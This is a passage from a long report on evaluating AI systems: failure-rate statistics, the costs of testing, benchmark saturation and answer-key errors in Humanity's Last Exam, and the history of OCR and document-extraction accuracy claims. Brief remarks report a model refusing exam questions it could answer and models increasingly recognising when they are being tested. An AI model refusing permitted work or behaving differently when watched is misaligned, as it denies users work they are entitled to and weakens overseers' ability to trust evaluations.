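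In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at the debate over how reliable anyone could prove software to be. Other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, but they denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Cheaper computers had made enormous tests possible, so they thought doubts about the software that runs the tests and the grader that judges the results now mattered more.

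The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In it, Kalra and Paddock applied the rule of three to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires about 96 deaths. For the invoice reader, the same precision would take about 9,600 invoices at a failure rate of 1%, and 96,000 at 0.1%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the cars become harder to assess as they get better.

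By March 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had covered 220.6 million miles with no human driver, still short of 275 million. But that was far more than it needed to show a difference in more common accidents. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reached statistically significant results after about 5.4 million miles. Its own data show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 94% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. In an independent analysis of about 50 million miles, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin, where the sample was small, was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

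The RAND figures were correct, but they applied to deaths, and the comparison with human drivers was for a modest improvement. Showing that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths would take 11 billion miles. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries in its main comparisons, and it found differences several times larger than 20%. An evaluator may need a far smaller test if they can count a more common failure or if they expect a large difference.

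### When the test costs more than the failures

The economic case for less testing is strongest when failures are rare and cheap. Suppose people use a product a million times a month and each failure costs the company $10. At a failure rate of 1%, the company loses $100,000 a month. It can rule out a rate that high with 299 trials, which cost about $300 at $1 per graded trial and are well worth paying for.

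Suppose the product improves until it fails only 0.01% of the time, and the monthly loss falls to $1,000. To confirm that the failure rate is below 0.01%, the company would need 29,956 trials in a row without a failure, which would cost about $30,000. The failures would take two and a half years to cost that much, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then. The test also wouldn't prevent any failures unless somebody found their causes and fixed them.

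The two costs move in opposite directions. When the failure rate falls by a factor of 100, the loss falls by a factor of 100 and the cost of the test rises by about the same factor. They are equal at this failure rate:

```
break-even rate = √( 3c / (u × L × m) )
```

Here c is the cost of a graded trial, u the number of uses a month, L the loss per failure, and m the number of months before the result goes out of date. In the example, the break-even failure rate is about 0.055% if the result lasts one month and 0.016% if it lasts a year. Below that rate, proving how reliable the product is costs more than its failures do.

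The choice between readers A and B shows the same thing on a smaller scale. With 10,000 invoices a month and $10 per mistake, B saves the company about $300 a month. Finding out that B is better could require checking both readers on 6,100 invoices. Even if that costs only $1 per invoice, the company would need about 20 months to recover the $6,100, so it might as well pick the cheaper reader.

A change in any of the figures can reverse the result, as this table shows for a failure rate of 0.01%.

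| Case | Monthly loss from failures | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Grading costs one cent per trial | $1,000 | $300 |
| 100 million uses a month | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Each failure costs $1,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |

Grading may well become that cheap. A company that has recorded 30,000 correct totals can reuse them to test the next model, and comparing totals by computer costs almost nothing. Where there is no answer key, a model judge could do most of the grading if it is accurate enough. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another way to combine a few expensive expert labels with many cheap ones from a judge. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% can't certify a failure rate of 0.01% on its own, so the one-cent figure is more plausible for invoice totals than for legal advice.

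The average cost of a failure is also easy to underestimate. If one failure in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million and the rest average $10, the rare loss doubles the average to about $20. At a failure rate of 0.01%, that loss would occur about once in a billion uses, so any affordable test would probably miss it.

A company doesn't always need a larger test when its product improves. Its losses depend on the number of failures, so the difference between a 0.01% and a 0.02% failure rate may be too small to matter. It could settle for evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, which would mean an expected loss of less than $10,000 a month. The testing for that costs about $3,000. Tests have to keep growing only if the company wants to know a small failure rate precisely, and many products don't require that.

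Before it tests, the company doesn't know whether the failure rate is 0.01%, as the case against testing assumes. Suppose the managers think the rate is probably 0.01% but might be 1%. A test of 299 trials costs $299. At least one trial would fail 95% of the time if the rate were 1%, but only 3% of the time if it were 0.01%. If the company can fix or replace a product with the higher rate, catching it saves $99,000 in the first month. Ignoring the cost of occasional false alarms, the test is worth its price unless the managers are already more than 99.7% sure that the rate is 0.01%.

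A product that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing the same test, so a pass would not rule out that failure rate. Such a product would cost the company $10,000 a month instead of $1,000. Whether to spend another $2,700 to rule it out depends on how likely the managers think that failure rate is and how long they expect to keep the model.

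## How tested tasks change as models improve

The case for testing less is strongest when a task stays the same for years, as reading invoice totals might. Benchmarks for the leading models change much faster, because researchers write a harder one once the best models score near the maximum on the current one. Evaluators drop most old tests from their rankings but keep some as regression tests.

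Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into an overall index, now replaces tests within months. In June 2026, 14% of the index's weight went to a customer-service test descended from τ-bench and 16% to version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a computer's command line (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By October, *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed both as "legacy" tests, and the index used Terminal-Bench 4.0. An earlier overhaul lowered the top scores from 73 on the old index to 50 or below on the new one, as VentureBeat reported, although the models hadn't got worse.

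A benchmark can also be saturated in one set-up but not another. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with a score of 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model got that score with a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps. With the standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep, it scored 62.7%.

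### How researchers built Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, came out in September 2020. Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* dates its saturation to 2024, when the leading models passed 90%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models, responded with a much harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone whose question they accepted could be a co-author.

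Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models failed it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Expert reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set. The organisers kept some questions private to check whether models had merely memorised the public ones.

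The launch scores were therefore very low. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, got 8.0%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, says that low scores are "partially by design". The scores were above zero because a model that fails a question once may guess the answer on another run. The organisers warned that, for the same reason, small gains near zero mean little.

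According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale AI and its partners paid people to report mistakes in the test until March 2025, and then removed the questions with confirmed errors. They also looked for questions that a model got right with a search engine and wrong without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

### The climb to 65%

Scores rose quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25.3%. The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's own tests, as reported by the software company Vellum and by a results page also called *Humanity's Last Exam*.

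| Model | Date | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Launch of the exam, January 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | Launch of the exam, January 2025 | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

The tools include web search, so a model might look up the answers instead of working them out. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had copied it from such a site.

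Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was about right for models with tools. AI Stats, an unofficial table, lists several scores of 50 to 51% for models released between July and December 2025, including one for GPT-5.2 Pro with search and code. Models without tools took a little longer. The highest score on Scale AI's leaderboard of May 1, 2026, reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 46.4%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Anthropic had by then reported 56.8% for Mythos Preview.

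Different testers can get noticeably different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 without tools. Artificial Analysis, which uses only the questions without images, reported 55.5%, with an older model answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 53% and refusals on 9% of the questions. A new model may refuse questions it could answer, which is a good reason to keep running old tests.

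Progress then slowed. Between April and September, Anthropic's best score rose by 4.1 points without tools and by only 0.3 with them. Refusals may explain some of the slowdown, and another likely reason is that many of the exam's official answers are wrong.

### Wrong answers in the key

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) wanted to use the exam's physics questions to study how well models check each other's reasoning. They closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of reasoning and had a single exact answer, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. Yeadon had contributed to the exam, and the team reported the errors to its organisers.

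Some of the other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that used it would be marked wrong even if its physics was correct.

The way the organisers selected questions probably made errors more common. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the difficulty check. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts involved a question with a wrong official answer, and no model happened to give that answer. These would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%, which is about five times the rate in the original submissions. Reviewers would catch some of these errors.

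Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ran a larger check in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts reviewed all 2,500 questions, and several models tried each one eight times. The team accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions dealt with missing assumptions and faulty notation as well as wrong answers, and many uncertain questions needed a specialist the team didn't have, so these counts don't show that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong.

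Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revisions, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the official answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, those faulty questions made up roughly a sixth to a third of the total. The corrected version may slightly inflate models' scores, because Zhai and colleagues used model answers to help find and repair the errors, although human experts made the final decisions.

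Errors on this scale limit how high a model can legitimately score. A model that knew all the physics would score only 84% on the 99 questions Yeadon and colleagues reviewed, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the official answers. If between a sixth and a third of the questions on the whole exam are seriously faulty, a perfect model would score between 67% and 83%. Fable 5.1's 65% may therefore be much closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

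Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions. The exam's creators have started HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions. Phan and colleagues had called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but the *Nature* version of their paper omits "final".

### Research mathematics

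New benchmarks have mainly moved toward harder knowledge questions, longer agent tasks, and tasks that people find easy but models still get wrong.

Exam writers must already know the answers to their questions, so what experts can write eventually limits how hard exams can get. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and that it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. The second batch of First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, came out in June 2026. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven of them right.

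A test with ten problems gives only a rough measure, because each problem is worth a tenth of the score. Grading is also slower than on an exam with short answers, since an expert may have to read a whole proof or someone may have to write it in a form that a computer can check. If models go on to solve problems that no person has solved, there will be no official answer to compare with. Mathematicians would still have to check those proofs, but that is closer to ordinary research than to testing a model.

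### Longer work by agents

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis updated GDPval-AA, its test of professional tasks, and raised the number of turns an agent could take from 100 to 250. Agent benchmarks made up half of its index at the time. By October, tests in which an agent does office work, writes software or runs scientific programs made up 60%.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a set of tax jobs in which an agent must go through a client's records and notice problems the client may have missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a November benchmark of work in eleven valuable fields, such as chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12%.

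These numbers look like the launch scores of Humanity's Last Exam, but a strict pass mark can also produce low scores. In the tax test, an attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the grading criteria, so an agent could get nine-tenths of a tax return right every time and still score zero. That pass mark is reasonable for a return nobody will check, but if an accountant will review the draft, the score understates the agent's usefulness.

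### Counting loops of rope

*ActiveVision* tests models on visual tasks that most people can do without training. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (July 2026) gave models 85 pictures and asked them to do things like follow a rope through a tangle, count separate patches of grassland or find shapes that match a template. They suspected that models look at an image once, summarise it and then reason from the summary, so they designed 17 kinds of task in which no short description would contain the answer.

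For each picture, a program drew a diagram with a known answer, then an image generator turned it into something like a photograph. For instance, overlapping curves became loops of rope on driftwood. Three people tried all the pictures and got 96.1% right on average, taking about 34 seconds per picture. Their accuracy also suggests that the official answers are mostly correct, which is much harder to check for graduate-level physics.

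The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine of 85 pictures right (10.6%) and failed every example of 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.5 cost nearly a hundred times as much per picture at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest. At the lowest setting, it got two right, the same number as when it couldn't see the pictures. When following a line, models usually went wrong within the first step or two, and when counting, they missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded pictures.

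Agents that could write their own image-processing programs did much better. Fable 5 reached 50.6%, with each picture costing $7.63 and taking about 14 minutes. But shadows and rough textures caused errors in the programs' output, which the agents often didn't notice. In one maze, Claude's program misclassified a shaded hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the route through the hedge even though it could view an image of that route. None of the three agents correctly counted the tangled loops in any picture.

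The test has only five pictures for each task, so the differences between the models mean little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance. These results are for July's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. In November, the best models answered nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions correctly. Most of the mistakes were still visual, so the weakness remains, though it may well have shrunk. Zhang and colleagues expect that they will have to make the tasks harder as models get better at describing images.

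### What a low first score shows

Models keep failing new benchmarks, but some of those failures come from how people build the benchmarks. The failures alone therefore don't prove that people will always need to evaluate models.

Suppose the invoice company tests a deterministic reader on 200 invoices and it misreads 12. If the company made those 12 into a new benchmark, the reader would score 0% on it. The company could do the same with a reader that misread one invoice in 10,000, though it would have to search through about 120,000 invoices to find 12 failures. Both readers would score 0%, but the first would be a serious problem for most companies and the second might not be. When someone selects questions because a model fails them, a low score shows that failures exist and that someone found enough of them to fill a test, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

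Selecting questions that current models fail can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose two models each fail 20% of a set of questions, and their mistakes are independent. If researchers keep only the questions the first model failed, it will score 0% on the new test, while the second will score 80%. A newer model could likewise seem much better just because it makes different mistakes. This effect probably explains only a small part of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Several models had to fail each question before it was included, so making different mistakes would help a new model less, and scores kept rising long after launch.

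The effort required to find failures would be a better measure than a benchmark's launch score of whether the need for testing is fading. Humanity's Last Exam got one usable question from about every five attempts by experts who were trying to write questions that models would fail. If a similar group needed 500 attempts per question with the models of 2027, that would support the view that evaluation will matter less, even if the resulting benchmark again had a launch score of 3%.

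This objection applies less to *ActiveVision*. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks they expected to expose a particular weakness, but a program generated the individual pictures at random, so the low scores show that models failed at those kinds of task in general. The tasks are still only a small, deliberately difficult part of what people use their eyes for.

Companies also have commercial reasons to create new benchmarks. Scale AI and Surge AI sell data to companies that train models, and a test that the best models fail helps them advertise more data. The labs also need new tests because old ones leak into training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI then used newer tests because the model's training data might have included those weaknesses. Models also increasingly recognise when they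 are being tested, so passing a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

If evaluators are going to test models, they need fresh questions because old ones leak. But a company that keeps its 200 invoices private has less need to replace them, and the steady supply of public benchmarks isn't evidence that it should.

### Larger tasks

AI systems still need evaluation as they improve because people give them larger jobs. Once a system that reads invoices gets totals right, a company might ask it to match each invoice to an order, then to question suppliers about discrepancies, and eventually to make the payments. Its good record on totals is little evidence of whether it will accuse the wrong supplier of overcharging. Each new job also needs new criteria, because comparing two numbers is no longer enough to judge the system's work.

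Longer jobs can also cancel out gains in reliability, because small error rates add up over many steps. An agent that fails at 1% of steps and can't correct its mistakes completes a ten-step job about 90% of the time. If a newer model fails at only 0.1% of steps but its jobs have 100 steps, it still completes about 90% of them. If the jobs grow to 250 steps, the limit in the updated GDPval-AA, the success rate falls to 78%.

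Testing would matter less if the failure rate per step fell faster than the number of steps per task grew, because a smaller share of tasks would then fail. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes would also reduce that share. Both could happen even as tasks get larger.

Some evidence suggests that tasks are growing, but much of it is indirect. Anthropic promotes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly on their ability to work autonomously, but it sells those models and wants customers to give them long jobs. Artificial Analysis's move towards agent tests shows what a testing firm thinks buyers want to know. Raising a turn limit doesn't show that customers' jobs have become two and a half times longer. Musing's experience at Basedash is more direct evidence, but it comes from a single company. The best evidence would be records from the same customers over several years, showing what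 they delegated and how often they had to correct the work.

Even if delegation to AI systems keeps growing, it won't grow everywhere. An accounts department may only need its invoice reader to produce correct totals. It can keep its 200 invoices as a regression test, run them when the model or the invoices change, and ignore new benchmarks in tax or mathematics. Companies that keep giving their systems new kinds of work have the greatest need for new evaluations.

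## Document extraction, a task repeatedly called solved

An accounts department can stop testing its invoice reader, apart from one regression test, only if reading invoices is a solved problem. For 30 years, people have described document extraction as solved or close to it. In 1996, researchers at a US government laboratory called the basic version of the problem solved. A software company advertised 99% accuracy in 1999, a columnist hoped to be rid of paper by 2005, and in early 2026 a model scored 94.6% on one of the field's most widely used benchmarks.

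These statements were mostly true of the documents they were meant to cover. People went wrong when they expected the same results from handwritten forms, old newspapers, phone photographs or long financial filings, or when they mistook the percentage of correct characters for the percentage of correct documents.

### Counting wrong characters

The early claims were about optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, began annual tests of OCR systems in 1992 with six systems and 132 pages. Rice, Jenkins and Nartker (1995), in *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy*, describe a much larger effort, with eight systems and more than three million characters from letters, scientific reports, magazines and newspapers. To make the answer key, different typists typed every passage four times and the researchers reconciled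 the versions. An error was any character that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace:

```
character accuracy = (characters − errors) / characters
```

The technology was improving quickly. The researchers had used the same magazine pages a year earlier, and the new versions from two companies, Caere and XIS, made 27 to 28% fewer errors on them than the old versions. A third company's new version made 6% more.

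Averages hid large differences between pages. The worst fifth of pages produced 50 to 60% of the errors in most samples, and 70 to 80% in the scientific reports. Scanning at 200 dots per inch instead of 300 increased errors by about half on business letters and by three-quarters on magazines. On standard-quality faxes, only two systems got more than 90% of characters right. An office could therefore expect results much better or much worse than the average, depending on whether it received clean letters or relied on faxes.

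For most of the test, the researchers also marked the blocks of text by hand and left out equations and figure labels. In a separate test, the systems had to find the text and put it in order themselves. Scientific pages were difficult because tables look a lot like columns of prose, and the software has to read columns one after the other but keep the rows of a table together.

### Handwritten census forms

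The 1996 claim came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) wrote that basic recognition of machine-printed characters had been "solved with sufficient accuracy". They meant that small tests no longer taught researchers anything, and they called for bigger ones of between 10,000 and a million characters, as the rule of three would suggest.

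They limited the claim to printed characters because of NIST's earlier results with handwriting. At a 1992 conference, NIST gave vendors isolated hand-printed characters to read. More than half of the vendors had error rates below 5% on digits, and the best systems were about as good as people. In 1994, NIST gave them real answers from the 1990 census, in which people had described their jobs. The systems got between 40% and 80% of the fields wrong.

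This is partly because small error rates add up over the characters in a field. At 95% accuracy per letter, with independent errors, only 36% of 20-letter answers would be entirely right. The software also had to work out where one letter ended and the next began, and some of the images came from poor microfilm. Among the organisations that took part in both conferences, Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between error rates on single characters and error rates on fields, so the first test would not have helped a buyer predict who would do best on the second.

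The best system did much better when it could skip the half of the fields it was least sure about. Its error rate on the rest was 6.3%, and people could have typed the skipped fields. In their report on the 1994 conference, NIST and the Census Bureau recommended only one thing to buyers, to test any system thoroughly on data from their own application.

### What 99% looked like on a desk

By the end of the 1990s, ordinary offices could buy good OCR. Caere claimed that OmniPage Pro was 99% accurate on laser-printed documents in standard fonts, and Route Fifty's *Top-notch accuracy makes OCR software package a must-have* (1999) reported test results that supported the claim. With odd fonts and photocopies of photocopies, accuracy stayed above 88% on all but the worst pages. A few months later, Nextgov's *Desktop OCR market serves up two strong contenders* (1999) reported more than 99% accuracy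 for a newer version, which made two mistakes on a spreadsheet with 800 cells.

A line of print has roughly 75 characters, so software with 99% character accuracy makes about three mistakes in every four lines, or 30 on a page of 3,000 characters. *The Paper Killer*, a 2004 column in MIT Technology Review, made the same calculation and dismissed advertisements for such software because about one error per line was unacceptable.

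Newer software changed the columnist's mind. One program converted five paragraphs from an old book without a mistake. Another, FineReader 7.0, read a bank statement correctly, including the dollars and cents of each returned check, which it couldn't have looked up in a dictionary. The columnist began scanning seven years of statements and hoped to be "paperless by 2005".

The test was small, and FineReader's publicist had supplied the software, but the result was still useful evidence. Five paragraphs contain perhaps 2,500 characters. By the rule of three, finding no errors in that many characters suggests an error rate below about 0.12% on similar pages, far better than the 1% the columnist had objected to. The result doesn't show how accurate the software was on other kinds of page.

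### Old newspapers

Meanwhile, libraries were running OCR on millions of pages that looked very different from bank statements. Tanner, Muñoz and Ros (2009), in *Measuring Mass Text Digitization Quality and Usefulness*, checked about 1% of the two million pages in the British Library's archive of 19th-century newspapers. They chose two of the clearest passages on each page, avoided tables and lists, and had typists enter the text twice for comparison.

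| What they counted | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Characters | 83.6% |
| Words | 78.0% |
| Words worth searching for | 68.4% |
| Names and other capitalized words | 63.4% |
| Numbers | 64.1% |

More than a third of the numbers were wrong, even in passages the researchers had picked for clarity. Nobody could have worked this out from the character accuracy. If errors were scattered evenly, 83.6% accuracy per character would leave only 41% of five-letter words correct, but 78% of words were correct because errors cluster in badly printed words.

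Tanner and colleagues considered suppliers' accuracy figures misleading because they usually came from perfect laser-printed text. In their experience, fully automatic OCR could exceed 99.98% accuracy on text printed after 1950 but rarely reached 85% on anything printed before 1900. In *How Good Can It Get?*, Holley (2009) of the National Library of Australia similarly concluded that the usual claims of 99% applied to clean new pages or to projects in which people helped the software. Holley also found that contractors often quoted the software's own confidence scores as if they measured accuracy. On 45 pages dated from 1803 to 1954, those scores ranged from 71% to 98%, but nobody had checked whether the characters were right.

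The newspaper archive was still useful because a name that matters to a story usually appears several times, so a search can find the article if the software reads the name correctly once. Tanner and colleagues estimated that if 90% of words were right, most search engines would find more than 98% of what people looked for in ordinary prose. The same accuracy would be too low for bookkeeping, where each figure has to be right.

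Benchmarks have hardly covered such material since. *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics* (Beyene and Dancy, 2026) reviewed 80 papers from 2006 to 2025 and found that historical newspapers from the Black American press rarely appeared in them. A high score on a modern benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would read these newspapers.

### Models that read the page directly

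For most of this history, companies used OCR to produce text and a second program to pick out the fields, so errors in the text caused errors in the fields. Since about 2023, vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, have been able to read an invoice's total directly from an image.

It is harder to identify who said that these models had solved the task. In *Lessons from a Decade of Document AI Work* (2026), a memoir of such projects, an engineer writes that each generation of technology came with its own version of "this will be enough". The current version is that a company can send its documents to a model and get the answers back. The engineer doesn't name anyone who said this, and considers it increasingly true for simple tasks, but not for large, messy documents where mistakes are serious.

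According to the engineer, each generation of systems mostly replaced one difficulty with another. Early systems looked for each field at a fixed place on the form, and got worse without warning when a supplier revised its layout. Later systems learned to find the fields, but only after people had drawn boxes around thousands of examples. Today's models need little of that labeling, and the effort goes into checking their output and deciding when a person should look at it.

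A narrower claim, that companies no longer need a separate OCR step, is easier to test. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies on two sets of business documents, one from supply chains and one from finance. Each model received the page image, the text from an OCR engine, or both. The researchers scored the results with F1, which falls when a model gives wrong values or leaves values out.

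The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 76.8 out of 100 with the image alone, 74.1 with the OCR text and 75.6 with both. Clearer instructions and field descriptions raised the image-only score to 78.9. Most of the researchers worked at SAP, the software company that had built the OCR engine, so they had no obvious reason to want the image alone to score highest. Weaker models still needed the OCR text. Claude 3 Opus scored 50.1 from images and 70.1 from text.

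*DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) compared separate OCR with vision-language models and found that the better method depends on the document. On handwriting, separate OCR had a character error rate of 9.9%, against 15.1% for vision-language models given task-specific instructions. The vision-language models did far better on photographed text in several languages. On medical prescriptions, both methods had character error rates of roughly two-thirds or more.

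Shen and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Benkirane and colleagues mostly used small ones, so the best current models would probably score higher. But the SAP experiment shows that the claim about OCR can be right even if the larger claim is wrong, because a model that doesn't need a separate OCR step may still get a large share of the values wrong.

### Two benchmarks, one scoring method

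OmniDocBench tests how well a model turns a whole page into text, tables and formulas. The current version has 1,355 pages from nine kinds of source, including academic papers and textbooks. It scores each part out of 100 by how closely the output matches the answer key, then averages them:

```
overall score = (text + tables + formulas) / 3
```

In early 2026, GLM-OCR, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 94.6% on OmniDocBench. LlamaIndex's *OmniDocBench is Saturated, What's Next for OCR Benchmarks?* took this as a sign that the benchmark was saturated, but argued that reading documents was far from solved. LlamaIndex sells a document-reading product, so it benefits if customers agree, but its main complaint about the scoring is reasonable. OmniDocBench accepts only one version of each page, so a model loses points if it splits a table in two or writes a number in a different notation,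 even if every value is right.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) offers better evidence. It introduces PureDocBench, a benchmark built by researchers mostly at Chinese universities and institutes. Language models wrote its 1,475 new pages as web code, covering documents from invoices to medical records. The researchers derived the correct text from the code, and people then reviewed it. Each page has three images: a clean one, one with simulated damage, and one with real damage, such as a phone photograph of a printout or a compressed screenshot.

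Fifty-eight models were tested with the same scoring method as OmniDocBench. The best average over the three versions was 79.7, and the mean was 63.8. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real photographs and screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| GLM-OCR | 68.7 | 63.1 | 58.3 |

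A company that chose a model by its results on clean pages would pick TeleOCR. If its staff then photographed their receipts, Gemini 3.6 Flash would have done better by nearly seven points.

GLM-OCR scored 26 points lower on PureDocBench's clean pages than on OmniDocBench, probably mainly because the new pages are harder or their format is less familiar. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.3% on OmniDocBench, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 20 points lower on the clean pages, at 70.0. GLM-OCR's makers may also have tuned it to the older benchmark.

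A score of 80 doesn't mean that a fifth of the text is wrong. LlamaIndex's complaint also applies to PureDocBench, which uses the same scoring. A third of the score depends on mathematical formulas, which few accounts departments need. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored two points higher on the real photographs than on the clean pages, which suggests that the score doesn't measure only how well a model reads. The drop from clean pages to photographs, which averaged 11.6 points, is more trustworthy because the content and the answer key stay the same.

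### Correct fields and correct documents

A company that pays invoices needs the whole record to be right, because a correct total is no use with the wrong bank account number. At 99% accuracy per field, again with independent errors, the share of 50-field documents without any error is:

```
0.99^50 ≈ 0.61
```

So 39% of the documents would contain at least one mistake. The chance of a mistake rises with the number of values in a document, and a supplier's statement with 2,000 rows and five columns has 10,000 values.

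| Values in a document | Error-free at 99% per value | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1,300 | under 0.01% | 27% | 88% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% |

Real errors aren't independent, and this usually raises the share of documents with no errors. At 99% accuracy per field, a 50-field document has half an error on average. If no document had more than one error, half of the documents would be clean, the lowest possible share. If the same number of errors were all in 1% of documents, with every field wrong, 99% would be clean.

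The Nevada tests suggest how much clustering to expect. If the worst fifth of the documents contain 55% of the errors, and the errors are otherwise random, the share of error-free documents rises from 61% to only about 65%. A company can easily measure its own share, because it can count error-free documents in any test that scores fields.

### Long financial records

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from late 2025 on records of this length. Each model received 35 PDFs and, for each kind of document, a list of fields to fill in. The answer key has 12,867 values, most of them from seven company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The list for these filings has 369 fields, and each filing has about 1,300 values.

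No model produced a usable record for any of the filings. Across all 35 documents, 107 of 210 attempts produced output in the required format, and in those, 72.9% of the fields were correct. Ferguson and colleagues are mostly employees of Contextual AI, which sells AI systems for business documents, so they have a reason to publicise failures like these.

The result of zero for the filings is less serious than it sounds. Of the 42 attempts on them, 20 failed because the model left a stray comma in its output, which strict software rejects. A programmer could remove the comma with a few lines of code, but the benchmark counted every value in those attempts as wrong. Another 19 attempts returned nothing usable. Elsewhere, both Claude models scored zero on ten loan agreements because Anthropic's service didn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. The Gemini and GPT models read the same agreements,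 which averaged 137 pages, and got 81 to 87% of the 13 fields right.

The length of the output seems to have mattered more than the length of the document. The loan agreements were the longest documents but required the shortest answers. Research papers had only 16 fields, but one was the list of references, which often ran to more than 100 entries. The models produced usable output on 39% of attempts at these papers. When Ferguson and colleagues used the companies' settings that are supposed to guarantee the right format, usable outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because the services rejected the more complicated lists of fields.

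Splitting a filing into sections and asking the model to extract one at a time might avoid many of these failures, and newer models may not even need that. Testing the result would still take a lot of work. People spent about eight hours on the answer key for each filing, whereas a bookkeeper can record an invoice total in seconds.

### Errors that look right

An empty output or a stray comma is easy to notice. The OCR systems of the 1990s also made their errors fairly visible. They put a special mark in place of characters they couldn't read and flagged others as doubtful. Rice and colleagues found that an editor who followed these marks could correct 20 to 45% of the errors by looking at only half of one percent of the text. Many of the remaining errors produced strings like "markars", which a spelling checker would catch.

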